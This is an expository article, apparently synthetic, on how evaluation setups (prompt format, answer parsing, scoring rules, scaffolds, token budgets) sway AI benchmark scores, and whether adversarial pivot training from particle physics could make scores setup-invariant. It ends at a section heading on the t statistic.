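# Training Benchmark Scores to Ignore the Evaluation Setup: Pivotal Quantities and Adversarial Invariance

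## Benchmark scores, evaluation setups and nuisance variables

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a way of marking the answers. Running a model on the items gives a score, usually a percentage, which people use to compare models. The score depends on both the model and the *setup*, which consists of the evaluator's choices about how to word the prompt, how to read the answers, which software to run the model in, and how much time and text to allow it. Two evaluators who test the same model on the same items can get different scores if their setups differ.

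Particle physicists have a similar problem, because their measurements of a particle also depend on the calibration of the detector. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, proposed removing that dependence through training. The network that analyses the data is trained against a second network, which tries to recover the unwanted quantity, here the calibration, from the first one's output. If a benchmark score were built the same way, nobody could work out the evaluation setup from the score.

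### A multiple-choice question, from file to score

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, the best models have saturated GPQA, so it is now useful mainly as a simple example. Each item is stored as a question, the possible answers and the correct answer. A program called a *harness* builds the prompts, calls the model, reads its answers and scores them. One widely used harness is lm-eval, which its developers describe in detail in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Each benchmark in lm-eval has a configuration that specifies the source of the items, the prompt template, the type of request sent to the model, and the rules for turning replies into a metric. An evaluator can change the prompt by editing one line.

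The harness first inserts the item into the template. The benchmark specifies the question and the options but not the words around them, which are called the *prompt format*. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows how much the prompt format for this test differs across four public libraries.

| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | Pick the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0.0 (models reached over the internet) |
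| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with a line of fixed form giving the letter | Varies with the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter (placed after the question) | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with a line of fixed form giving the letter | A generic one | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction placed before the question. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word; at zero, it always chooses the most likely one. Chat models are also designed for prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends, but an evaluator may leave the template out. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge in six languages, omits it from the main experiments because some of the models had none.

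Next the evaluator needs an answer, and there are two common ways to get one. The model can write a reply, which the harness then searches for a letter. Or the model writes nothing, and the harness reads off how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the log-likelihood is

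$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Since every extra token adds another negative term, the sum favours short options. Take a two-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.3, and a five-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5. With natural logarithms the sums are −2.4 and −3.5, so the short option wins. Divide each sum by its number of tokens and the values become −1.2 and −0.7, so the long one wins. The model and the question are the same in both cases, and the evaluator's arithmetic has decided the answer. Biderman and colleagues list two further corrections in use: one divides by length in bytes, and the other subtracts the option's log-likelihood when the question is missing.

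An evaluator's choice of *scoring rule* depends partly on custom and partly on access. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihoods are more common for models fresh from pretraining, which lack the question-and-answer format, while matching written replies is standard for models that have had further training. Many companies do not expose their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a three-option test of higher mathematics, therefore uses log-likelihoods for open-weight models and written replies for closed ones. Any gap between the two groups' scores thus combines differences between the models and between the scoring rules.

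When a model writes out its reply, the evaluator must also choose how to extract the answer. The harness usually finds the letter with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. If the pattern matches only the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, a model that ends with "so it must be B" gets no credit for a correct answer unless the evaluator widens the pattern. Some requests also fail before they reach the model. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For its public benchmarking page, it normally resolves the errors before reporting scores.

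The final score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 100 questions in one subject and 50% of 900 questions in another. Its average is 54% over questions and 70% over subjects. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues estimate that this choice changes scores by several percentage points.

### A coding task, run through a scaffold

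SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model is given an issue, which is a user's description of a bug or a missing feature, and has to write a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's code. In the agentic version described in EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, the model has to find the relevant files without hints.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called the *scaffold*, to give it tools, memory and retries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" or "scaffold" for the program that lets the model act, and "evaluation harness" for the one that runs and grades the test.

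*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes the loop of mini-SWE-agent, one of the simplest scaffolds. The opening message includes an instruction to reply with exactly one code block containing one shell command. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. If the reply has the wrong format or the command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message and continues the loop. The loop stops when a command's output begins with an agreed completion marker, or when the run reaches a cost or step limit.

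The harness then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. A problem counts as solved only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The score is the share of problems solved, and according to Anthropic, the best models have scored above 80%.

The benchmark supplies the issue and the tests, but the evaluator chooses nearly everything else: the tools, the wording of the opening message, the time limit for a command, the budget, and what happens to old output once the conversation grows too long for the model to read. A different scaffold might summarise that output, or run a second model to search the code. Epoch AI reports that such changes can shift a single model's score on this benchmark by up to 15 percentage points. The computing environment is another variable. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in its tests of two 2025 models because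 of infrastructure problems.

Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them. If a model solves a problem on 75% of attempts, the chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42%, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. Both are legitimate summaries of the same behaviour, but they suit different purposes.

One way to handle this variation is to fix the setup. The SWE-bench maintainers run a leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, at temperature zero where the model permits it, so the entries are comparable with each other. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a ranking from one fixed scaffold holds only for that scaffold, and a different agent loop may suit a different model.

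### The quantity of interest and the nuisance variable

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, want to know how often collisions produce a Higgs boson. In *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024) turned this task into a public contest with simulated data. Entrants had to estimate the signal strength $\mu$, the number of Higgs events divided by the number that the Standard Model, the reference theory of particle physics, predicts. The contest used Higgs bosons that decay into pairs of tau particles. These are hard to pick out because Z bosons, which are far more common, also decay into tau pairs. Two weeks of simulated data contained about 1,015 Higgs events and 1,002,000 Z events.

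The Higgs boson is heavier than the Z boson, so the energies of the decay products help to tell the events apart. But the detector's energy scale is uncertain. Benato and colleagues represent the error as a factor $\alpha$: if a tau's measured momentum is $P$, its true momentum is $\alpha P$, with $\alpha$ close to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025) simplifies the problem to distinguishing Higgs from Z events and keeps only this factor, because both kinds of event contain a tau whose energy it distorts.

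The visible mass is computed from the two decay products that the detector can see, and it grows with the square root of each one's energy, so a one-percent error in one energy shifts the mass by only half a percent. But if that shift carries one Z event in a thousand across the line an analyst has drawn between Z-like and Higgs-like events, it adds about a thousand false Higgs events, roughly as many as there are real ones. An analyst who ignored the error could then report a $\mu$ near 2 when the true value was 1.

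Here $\mu$ is the quantity of interest and $\alpha$ is a *nuisance variable*, which affects the data but is not what the experiment is meant to measure. Statisticians call a nuisance variable a nuisance parameter when it is an unknown constant in a statistical model, as $\alpha$ is.

Benchmark scores fit the same picture if the model's ability replaces $\mu$ and the setup replaces $\alpha$. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal reasoning about AI evaluation, shows this in a causal diagram. One arrow runs from ability to score. Another runs from prompt formatting to score, bypassing ability, and adds variation unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. The fit is imperfect in three ways. First, some setup choices, such as the tools in a scaffold, may be part of the ability that a user cares about. Second, $\alpha$ is a single number with a known spread, whereas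 a setup is a bundle of choices, most of which have no natural order and no agreed range. Third, a physicist does not know $\alpha$, while an evaluator can record her setup. However, someone comparing two published scores is often closer to the physicist's position, because papers omit many setup details.

### Classifiers, losses and representations

A *classifier* is a function that takes in data and estimates which of several classes the data came from. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), uses the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector's sensors. A simulator supplies examples $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The classifier $f_\phi$ is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers $\phi$. It turns the sensor readings into one number, which can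 serve as the estimated probability of a proton. The physicist picks a threshold and counts everything above it as a proton. Physics papers often call this number a score too, but it describes one collision, whereas a benchmark score summarizes a whole run.

Training needs a measure of error. *Cross-entropy* charges the classifier the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true label. In base 2, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15, a probability of 0.5 costs 1, and a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3. The average cost over the $n$ examples is the *training loss*,

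$$R(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)).$$

Gradient descent lowers $R$ by repeatedly computing the direction in which $R$ rises fastest and moving $\phi$ a little the other way. If a feature separates the classes in the training examples, training will use it, even if the feature shifts with the energy scale. To make a classifier insensitive to the energy scale, we must build that requirement into the loss or enforce it in some other way.

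Between input and output, a network computes intermediate numbers, layer by layer, which form its *representation* of the input. In a small demonstration by Louppe and colleagues, the classifier has two inner layers of 20 numbers each and a single output. One can try to remove information about the nuisance variable from the representation or only from the output. Removing it from the representation is stricter because this also removes it from the output, which the network computes from the representation alone. The representation can still contain information about the nuisance variable when the output contains none. Louppe and colleagues require only that the output contain none.

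### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much of a trace remains, one needs a measure of information. *Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. If $Z$ takes the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

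Now let an evaluator toss a fair coin in private. On heads she runs a model in setup A, on tails in setup B, and she announces only whether the score $S$ was high or low. Suppose setup A gives a high score 80% of the time and setup B 20% of the time. A listener who hears "high" should put the chance of heads at 80%, and the entropy of an 80–20 coin is 0.72 bits. By symmetry the same uncertainty remains after "low". This average remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid S)$, and the *mutual information* is the amount by which the announcement has reduced the listener's uncertainty:

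$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

If both setups had given a high score 60% of the time, learning that the score was high would have left the odds even, and the mutual information would have been zero. Zero mutual information rules out every kind of dependence, not only a difference in averages. Suppose setup A always yields a score of 60, and setup B yields 50 or 70 with equal chance. The averages are equal, but a single score reveals which setup the coin picked, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit. Louppe and colleagues rely on the fact that the conditional entropy never exceeds $H(Z)$ and equals it only when the score and the nuisance variable are independent.

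If the listener states a probability for heads and we measure her loss with cross-entropy, her lowest possible average loss is $H(Z \mid S)$. This is 0.72 bits in the first example, compared with 1 bit for somebody who has heard nothing. A trained model can therefore take the listener's place, and we can use its loss to estimate how much the score reveals. A bad listener has a higher loss than necessary, which makes the score seem to reveal less than it does.

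### The question

Ordinary benchmark scoring uses a fixed rule that marks each item and averages the results. A trained score $S$ would instead be the output of a function learned from the records of many runs. Let $Z$ be the evaluation setup. Can training reduce $I(Z;S)$ to zero, so that the score contains no information about the setup, and would that score measure the model any better?

A score can be independent of the evaluation setup without measuring ability. For example, a rule that gives every model 50 points has no mutual information with either. Louppe and colleagues avoid this outcome by keeping the ordinary classification loss in the objective, so their network still has to distinguish signal from background. They can do this because a simulator provides the true label for every training example. No simulator provides a language model's true ability, so training a benchmark score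 requires a substitute for those labels.

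## When a setup choice is a nuisance and when it is part of the ability measured

Before training a benchmark score to ignore the setup, evaluators have to decide which parts it should ignore. Physicists rarely face this decision, since nobody wants a measurement of the Higgs boson to depend on the detector's energy scale. The decision is harder for AI agents, because a scaffold changes the score and some readers of the score will use that scaffold.

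### The object of measurement

Two people are reading the same coding leaderboard. The first wants a model to build into her own software, with her own tools and prompts. The second wants to buy a finished coding agent, model and scaffold together. Suppose the leaderboard covers two models in two scaffolds, with these invented scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 52 | 62 |
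| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 66 | 56 | 61 |

The second reader is comparing four products, and model A in scaffold 1 is the best of them. Every difference in the table matters to her. The first reader will use a scaffold that is not in the table, so she looks at the averages, 62 and 60, and treats the 20-point difference between A's two scores as error. Psychometricians call what the scores should compare the *object of measurement*. For the first reader it is the model, and for the second it is the model together with its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They treat how well a model suits a scaffold as signal for someone choosing a complete system and as error for someone ranking models.

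We can split each score in the table into parts. The overall average is 61, model A averages 1 point above it, and scaffold 1 averages 5 points above it. If these effects simply added up, A would score 67 in scaffold 1. It scores 72, and the extra 5 points are the *model-setup interaction*, the part of the score specific to that pairing. In scaffold 2, A scores 5 points below the sum, and B shows the opposite pattern across the two scaffolds. Because the interaction is larger than the average difference between the models, A scores higher in scaffold 1 and B scores higher in scaffold 2.

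We can classify a setup choice by stating the claim that the score should support and asking whether that claim would still be about the same thing if the choice changed. If it would, the choice is a nuisance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's score is evidence of the model's capability only if the evaluator leaves to the model every decision that the benchmark is meant to test. If a benchmark is meant to test recovery from errors, but the scaffold automatically repeats every failed call, the evaluator can either let the model decide whether to retry or report the score as that of the whole system.

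| Setup choice | In a claim about the model | In a claim about the model with its scaffold | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | Nuisance | Nuisance | Very little |
| Answer parsing | Nuisance, unless the claim covers following a format | Part of the system if the product parses replies the same way | Whether following a format is an ability |
| Prompt wording | Nuisance | Part of the system if the product fixes the prompt | Whether each model should get a prompt tuned to it |
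| Token budget | A condition that the claim should state | Part of the system | Whether the same model with more room to think is a different model |
| Retries | Nuisance, or part of the test if the claim covers recovery from errors | Part of the system | Whether the model or the scaffold should handle them |
| Tools | Nuisance | Part of the system | Which tools a fair test provides |

### Option order, answer parsing and prompt wording

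Option order is the clearest nuisance in the table. Moving the right answer from B to D does not change a claim about someone's knowledge of chemistry, and neither does labelling the options with digits instead of letters.

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured how much such choices matter by giving 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 four-option questions, drawn from four standard benchmarks, in 26 setups. In 24 of the setups, the model wrote its answer, and the setups combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats: letters with full stops, letters in parentheses, digits, and an explicit instruction to reply with a letter. In the other two, the harness gave the model a fill-in prompt and picked the option with the highest length-corrected log-likelihood, so the order of the options did not matter. The models always output their most likely next token,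 so random sampling cannot explain the differences between setups.

Scores for gemma4-31b ranged from 31% in its worst setup to 89% in its best. Even mixtral-8x7b, which had the narrowest range, varied from 48% to 66%. Four models ranked first in at least one setup. The model gemma4-31b won 16 setups with a median lead of about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight with a median lead of about 100. The other two won one setup each, llama3.3-70b by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three.

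Those last two wins came in the two setups with likelihood scoring. An evaluator who considers that rule unsuitable for chat models can drop both setups, which leaves two winners. Which of the two wins still depends on a trivial choice, whether the format uses letters or digits. gemma4-31b won under every option order in both of the plain letter formats, and qwen3-14b did in the digit format.

Parupudi also compared the three kinds of choice. The models got 75% of the questions right on average in the reference setup, which used letters, the original order and written answers. Only 60% of the questions stayed correct under all six orders, 40% under all four prompt formats, and 31% when the model also had to be right under both likelihood setups. Changing the scoring rule therefore caused the largest drop, even though the grid has fewer variants of it than of the other choices. Some of that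 drop may come from the fill-in prompt, which changed along with the scoring rule.

The same paper also reports that, on average, 85% of the answers a model got right in the reference setup were wrong in at least one other setup. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 26 setups give an answer many chances to fail. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each setup would be right in all 26 only about a quarter of the time. The finding that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tie on the questions both answer consistently also calls for caution, because it is based on only 72 to 336 questions per pair, less than a tenth of the total.

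Answer parsing can cause even larger errors, including in benchmarks already in use. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found 15 recurring kinds of failure. In one task, the benchmark's program could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, both of them correct. It ignored the rest and reported a score of 100%, whereas counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. A rerun with a common harness that read answers by their meaning gave 70.9%. In another benchmark, a security model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

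These are the worst cases. Across the eight models whose scores changed with the extraction rule, the median gap was 1.3 percentage points. Most models therefore lose little from an imperfect parser, but a few lose nearly all of their score. The error is hard to notice in an average, yet it badly distorts any comparison that includes one of those few models.

Berriche and colleagues checked what the eight benchmarks were meant to test and found that none aimed to test whether a model follows a required format, so a correct answer that the parser misses is a measurement error. Following the format would be part of the ability measured if the benchmark tested instruction following, or if the model were being evaluated for a product in which another program has to read its replies.

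The scoring rule is harder to settle. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the harness searched its written replies for an answer and 86.6% when the harness compared log-likelihoods. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on written replies and 59.2% on log-likelihoods. This is the kind of model-setup interaction shown in the invented table, and which model scores higher depends on the rule. Berriche and colleagues do not regard either rule as better in general. An evaluator who cares about what users see has a reason to prefer written replies, but that reason comes from the claim she wants to make, not from the benchmark.

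Prompt wording is a nuisance when the claim is about the model, because users word their requests in many ways. Some prompts are also faulty. CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, had a placeholder in its answer template that four of the ten models misread, and two of those returned mostly empty replies. Another benchmark instructed models to select the correct answers, but some of its questions sounded as if they had only one. Depending on the model, 10% to 33% of replies to multiple-answer questions named a single option. Repairing such prompts is uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether each model should get a prompt tuned to it. Scores from tuned prompts measure what a model can do for an expert who has worked on the prompt, whereas scores from a shared prompt measure what it does for someone who has not.

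To measure the combined effect, Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through their common harness. Nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the computer security questions from MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low. The common harness also involves setup choices, including which language model to use as judge. The shifts show that the rankings depend on the setup, but not whether the new rankings are right.

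### Token budgets, retries and tools

A token budget can be so small that no claim about a model's ability would justify it. SecEval, another of the audited benchmarks, limited replies to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected limits below 16, so every request failed. The harness then found stray letters in the error messages, counted some of them as correct answers and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. On RedSage-Bench, the harness stopped each reply at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while still reasoning. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

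Many models do better when they reason for longer, so larger budgets can be treated either as a nuisance or as part of the ability measured. Hardy and colleagues count one model at two reasoning settings as two models, which makes the setting part of what they measure. Another evaluator could treat the setting as a setup choice and average over it. Both approaches are coherent, but they will produce different amounts of variation between models, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret the results correctly.

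Retries show what happens when a scaffold takes over the work that a benchmark claims to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The service returns the records page by page, with duplicates, summary rows and occasional errors mixed in. They distinguish three levels of scaffolding:

- At L0, the scaffold fetches every page, retries after errors, removes duplicates and submits the result.
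- At L1, the scaffold handles the pages and the final file, and the model only chooses whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2, the model does all of this itself.

The published leaderboard used L0. Two frontier models both scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test at L0, seven models submitted byte-identical files. The original scoring rule had checked the form of a submission and not its contents, but scoring the same files against the true records still left all seven tied. At L2, eight models' scores against the true records ranged from 0.974 to 0, where 1 is perfect.

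Moving from L0 to L2 gives decisions back to the model, which removes the scaffold's contribution but can also change which ability the test measures. At L2, the model must also write out the whole cleaned set of records. Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so its score of 0 mixes recovery from errors with a clerical task. L1 would separate the two, but no model chose to skip in any of 120 attempts, so there was no difference in decisions to measure.

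Published scores for the same model differ widely depending on the tools and the rest of the scaffold, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues had collected many examples by May 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, a gap of 9.5 points. By comparison, six leading models in the standard scaffold were all within 4.9 points of each other. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard from Princeton University, has wider gaps on a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was almost 48 points. Different teams built these scaffolds, with different budgets, and several of the other published examples come from companies writing about their own products. We can tell from these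 figures how large the gaps can be, but not which component causes them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran a small crossed experiment in which three models each attempted the same 100 problems in the same three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the conversation and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Each score below averages two runs.

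| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

They report that scores varied 7.8 times as much across scaffolds as across models. That ratio depends heavily on the design, because they chose models that were almost level on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. If we split the nine scores as in the invented example, the scaffolds' average effects account for 88% of the variance, the models' for 3% and the interaction for 9%. When all the models share a scaffold, its average effect doesn't change their ranking, because it raises or lowers every score equally. The ranking then depends on the models' average effects and the interaction, and the interaction accounts for about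 three times as much variance. If we compare each pair of models on each pair of scaffolds, the order of the models reverses in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt in 200.

### Splitting the variance by source

With more models and scaffolds, one can use *generalizability theory* to estimate these parts of the variance and predict from them how well a leaderboard ranks models. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for psychological measurement. It treats a score as a sum of contributions from the person tested, the questions, the examiners and their combinations, and estimates how much each contribution varies. For agents, the model replaces the person and the scaffold replaces the examiner.

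Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to HAL, with 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Let $\sigma^2_M$ be the variance of the models' average ability, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and $\sigma^2_{IM}$ the variance of the interaction between models and tasks. Everything left over goes into $\sigma^2_e$. If each model attempts $n_i$ tasks in each of $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the resulting ranking of models is

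$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a + \sigma^2_e/(n_i n_a)}.$$

The numerator is the signal, and the three added terms in the denominator are the error. A value of 1 means the scores order the models exactly as an average over all similar tasks and scaffolds would. The formula omits the scaffolds' average effect because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their order.

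If the object of measurement is the model together with its scaffold, the scaffold's effect $\sigma^2_A$ and the interaction both count as signal:

$$E\rho^2_{MA} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA}}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA} + (\sigma^2_{IM} + \sigma^2_{IA} + \sigma^2_e)/n_i},$$

where $\sigma^2_{IA}$ is the variance of the interaction between tasks and scaffolds. Now every error term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate this reliability at 0.935 to 0.994. For models alone they get 0.148 to 0.841 from the same data.

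More tasks cannot close that gap. In the first formula, letting $n_i$ grow without limit removes two error terms and leaves

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a}.$$

If the interaction varies as much as the models do, a ranking from one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it uses. Two scaffolds raise the ceiling to 0.67 and five raise it to 0.83. Repeating a test in the same scaffold only measures the advantages specific to that scaffold more precisely. In HAL, unlimited tasks would raise reliability most on a customer-service benchmark, by 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on real websites, 300 tasks give a reliability of 0.148 and infinitely many would give 0.153.

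These estimates are rough because each benchmark in HAL has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. For Online-Mind2Web, they estimate agreement at 0.151, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, anywhere from almost no agreement to a fair amount.

A reliable score is also harder to achieve than a reliable ranking. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, a scaffold that adds ten points to every model can change the answer without changing the ranking. The formula for score reliability therefore counts the scaffolds' average effect as error, while the formula for ranking reliability leaves it out. Hardy and colleagues find score reliability near zero for several HAL benchmarks. A score that contains no information about the setup has to meet this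 stricter standard, because a ten-point increase for every model would reveal information about the scaffold.

### Where models and scaffolds cross

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reaches conclusions that sound much kinder to the model. The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The ability of a run is a sum,

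$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}},$$

and the log-odds of solving a task are this ability minus the task's difficulty. One unit of ability, a *logit*, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The last term, $\delta$, is the part that the separate effects of model and scaffold leave unexplained. Evaluators can also use such a model to correct scores for the setup, which is the main rival to training the setup away.

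Bulut fitted this to 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Over all runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and their pairing for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a strong run is the only record of both its model and its scaffold, we cannot tell from the data which of them made it strong. The estimated contribution of each then depends on the statistical method's starting assumptions, and a score trained on the same records would have the same problem.

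Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the part of the leaderboard where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. There the model's share rises to 81%, with 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pair. Only 35 runs remain, with ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for an agent at a computer terminal, supports the result, and far more of its models and scaffolds meet this condition. Over all 143 runs, the shares are 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pair. In the part that meets the condition, they are 91%, 5% and 4%.

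The pair's share is small, and not all of it is interaction. Runs with the same labels can differ because of the scaffold's version, the number of attempts allowed or chance, and $\delta$ includes these differences as well as errors in the records. Bulut dropped two runs whose result files marked most or all tasks as unsolved, contradicting their reported scores. Including them made the estimated variance of the pair term more than five times as large.

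Hardy and colleagues conclude that leaderboards often rank models poorly, while Bulut concludes that the model matters most. These conclusions differ partly because they rest on different quantities. A variance share divides up the spread among past runs, while a reliability predicts whether a ranking would hold for new tasks and scaffolds. But this can't fully explain the contrast, because we can convert one quantity into the other. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut estimates a variance of 5.11 for models and 0.31 for pairs. With one scaffold, the ceiling formula then gives 5.11 / (5.11 + 0.31) = 0.94, whereas Hardy and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.55 for HAL's short version of the same benchmark.

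The rest of the contrast must come mainly from the data. The runs on SWE-bench Verified span three years and solved between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks. Such a wide range of models makes $\sigma^2_M$ large and ranking easier. Hardy and colleagues warn that their figures describe current models that are close together, and that a benchmark could have ranked an older, more varied group reliably. The scaffolds differ as well. HAL typically compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the particular benchmark, which is likely to produce interactions.

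Some of HAL's benchmarks also have few models that ran in more than one scaffold. On the short version of SWE-bench Verified, HAL has 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 combinations, so just two models ran in both. The ceiling of 0.55 depends heavily on those two models and on the method's assumptions, so the figure of 0.94 is probably more trustworthy for this benchmark. Online-Mind2Web has the lowest reliability of all, even though ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so too few shared models can't be the explanation there. The interaction may be larger when agents browse the web than when they write code, but Bulut has no web benchmark that could test this.

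### What the interaction means for a single ranking

In any one scaffold, the gap between two models is the difference in their average abilities plus the difference between their two pair terms. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, the pair terms have a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $0.56\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.79. If the pair terms follow a normal distribution, as Bulut assumes, two models half a logit apart on average will swap places in about one scaffold in four, and two models two logits apart will swap in fewer than one in a hundred. The models' average abilities have a standard deviation of about 2.3 logits, so most pairs are far enough apart to keep their order.

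The recorded reversals are consistent with this. Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds and found that the order reversed in two of 15 cases, both with small gaps. Individual interactions between model and scaffold can still be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent but 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Models of similar strength change order more often. In the fragility grid, the average setup reversed about 29% of the 66 pairs of models relative to the reference setup. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. Each combination had only 15 tasks, so this could be due to chance.

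Anyone reporting a single ranking therefore needs to state which setup it holds for, or which setups it averages over and with what weights. The weights matter when model and setup interact. In the invented table, both scaffolds count equally and model A leads by 62 to 60. If scaffold 2 instead gets three quarters of the weight because three quarters of users work in it, A's average falls to 57 and B leads with 60. Training a score to ignore the setup does not avoid this choice, because the mixture of setups in the training data then sets the weights.

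## Pivotal quantities and what they are not

The method of Louppe and colleagues takes its name from the *pivotal quantity*, or pivot, which statisticians used to remove nuisance parameters by algebra long before anyone trained a network to do it. *Pivotal quantities* (2016), a set of lecture notes from UW-Madison, defines a pivot as a known function $q(X, \theta)$ of the data $X$ and the parameter $\theta$ whose distribution does not depend on any unknown quantity. Because $\theta$ is unknown, nobody can compute the pivot's value from the data alone, but its distribution is known, which is enough to build a confidence interval.

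### The t statistic

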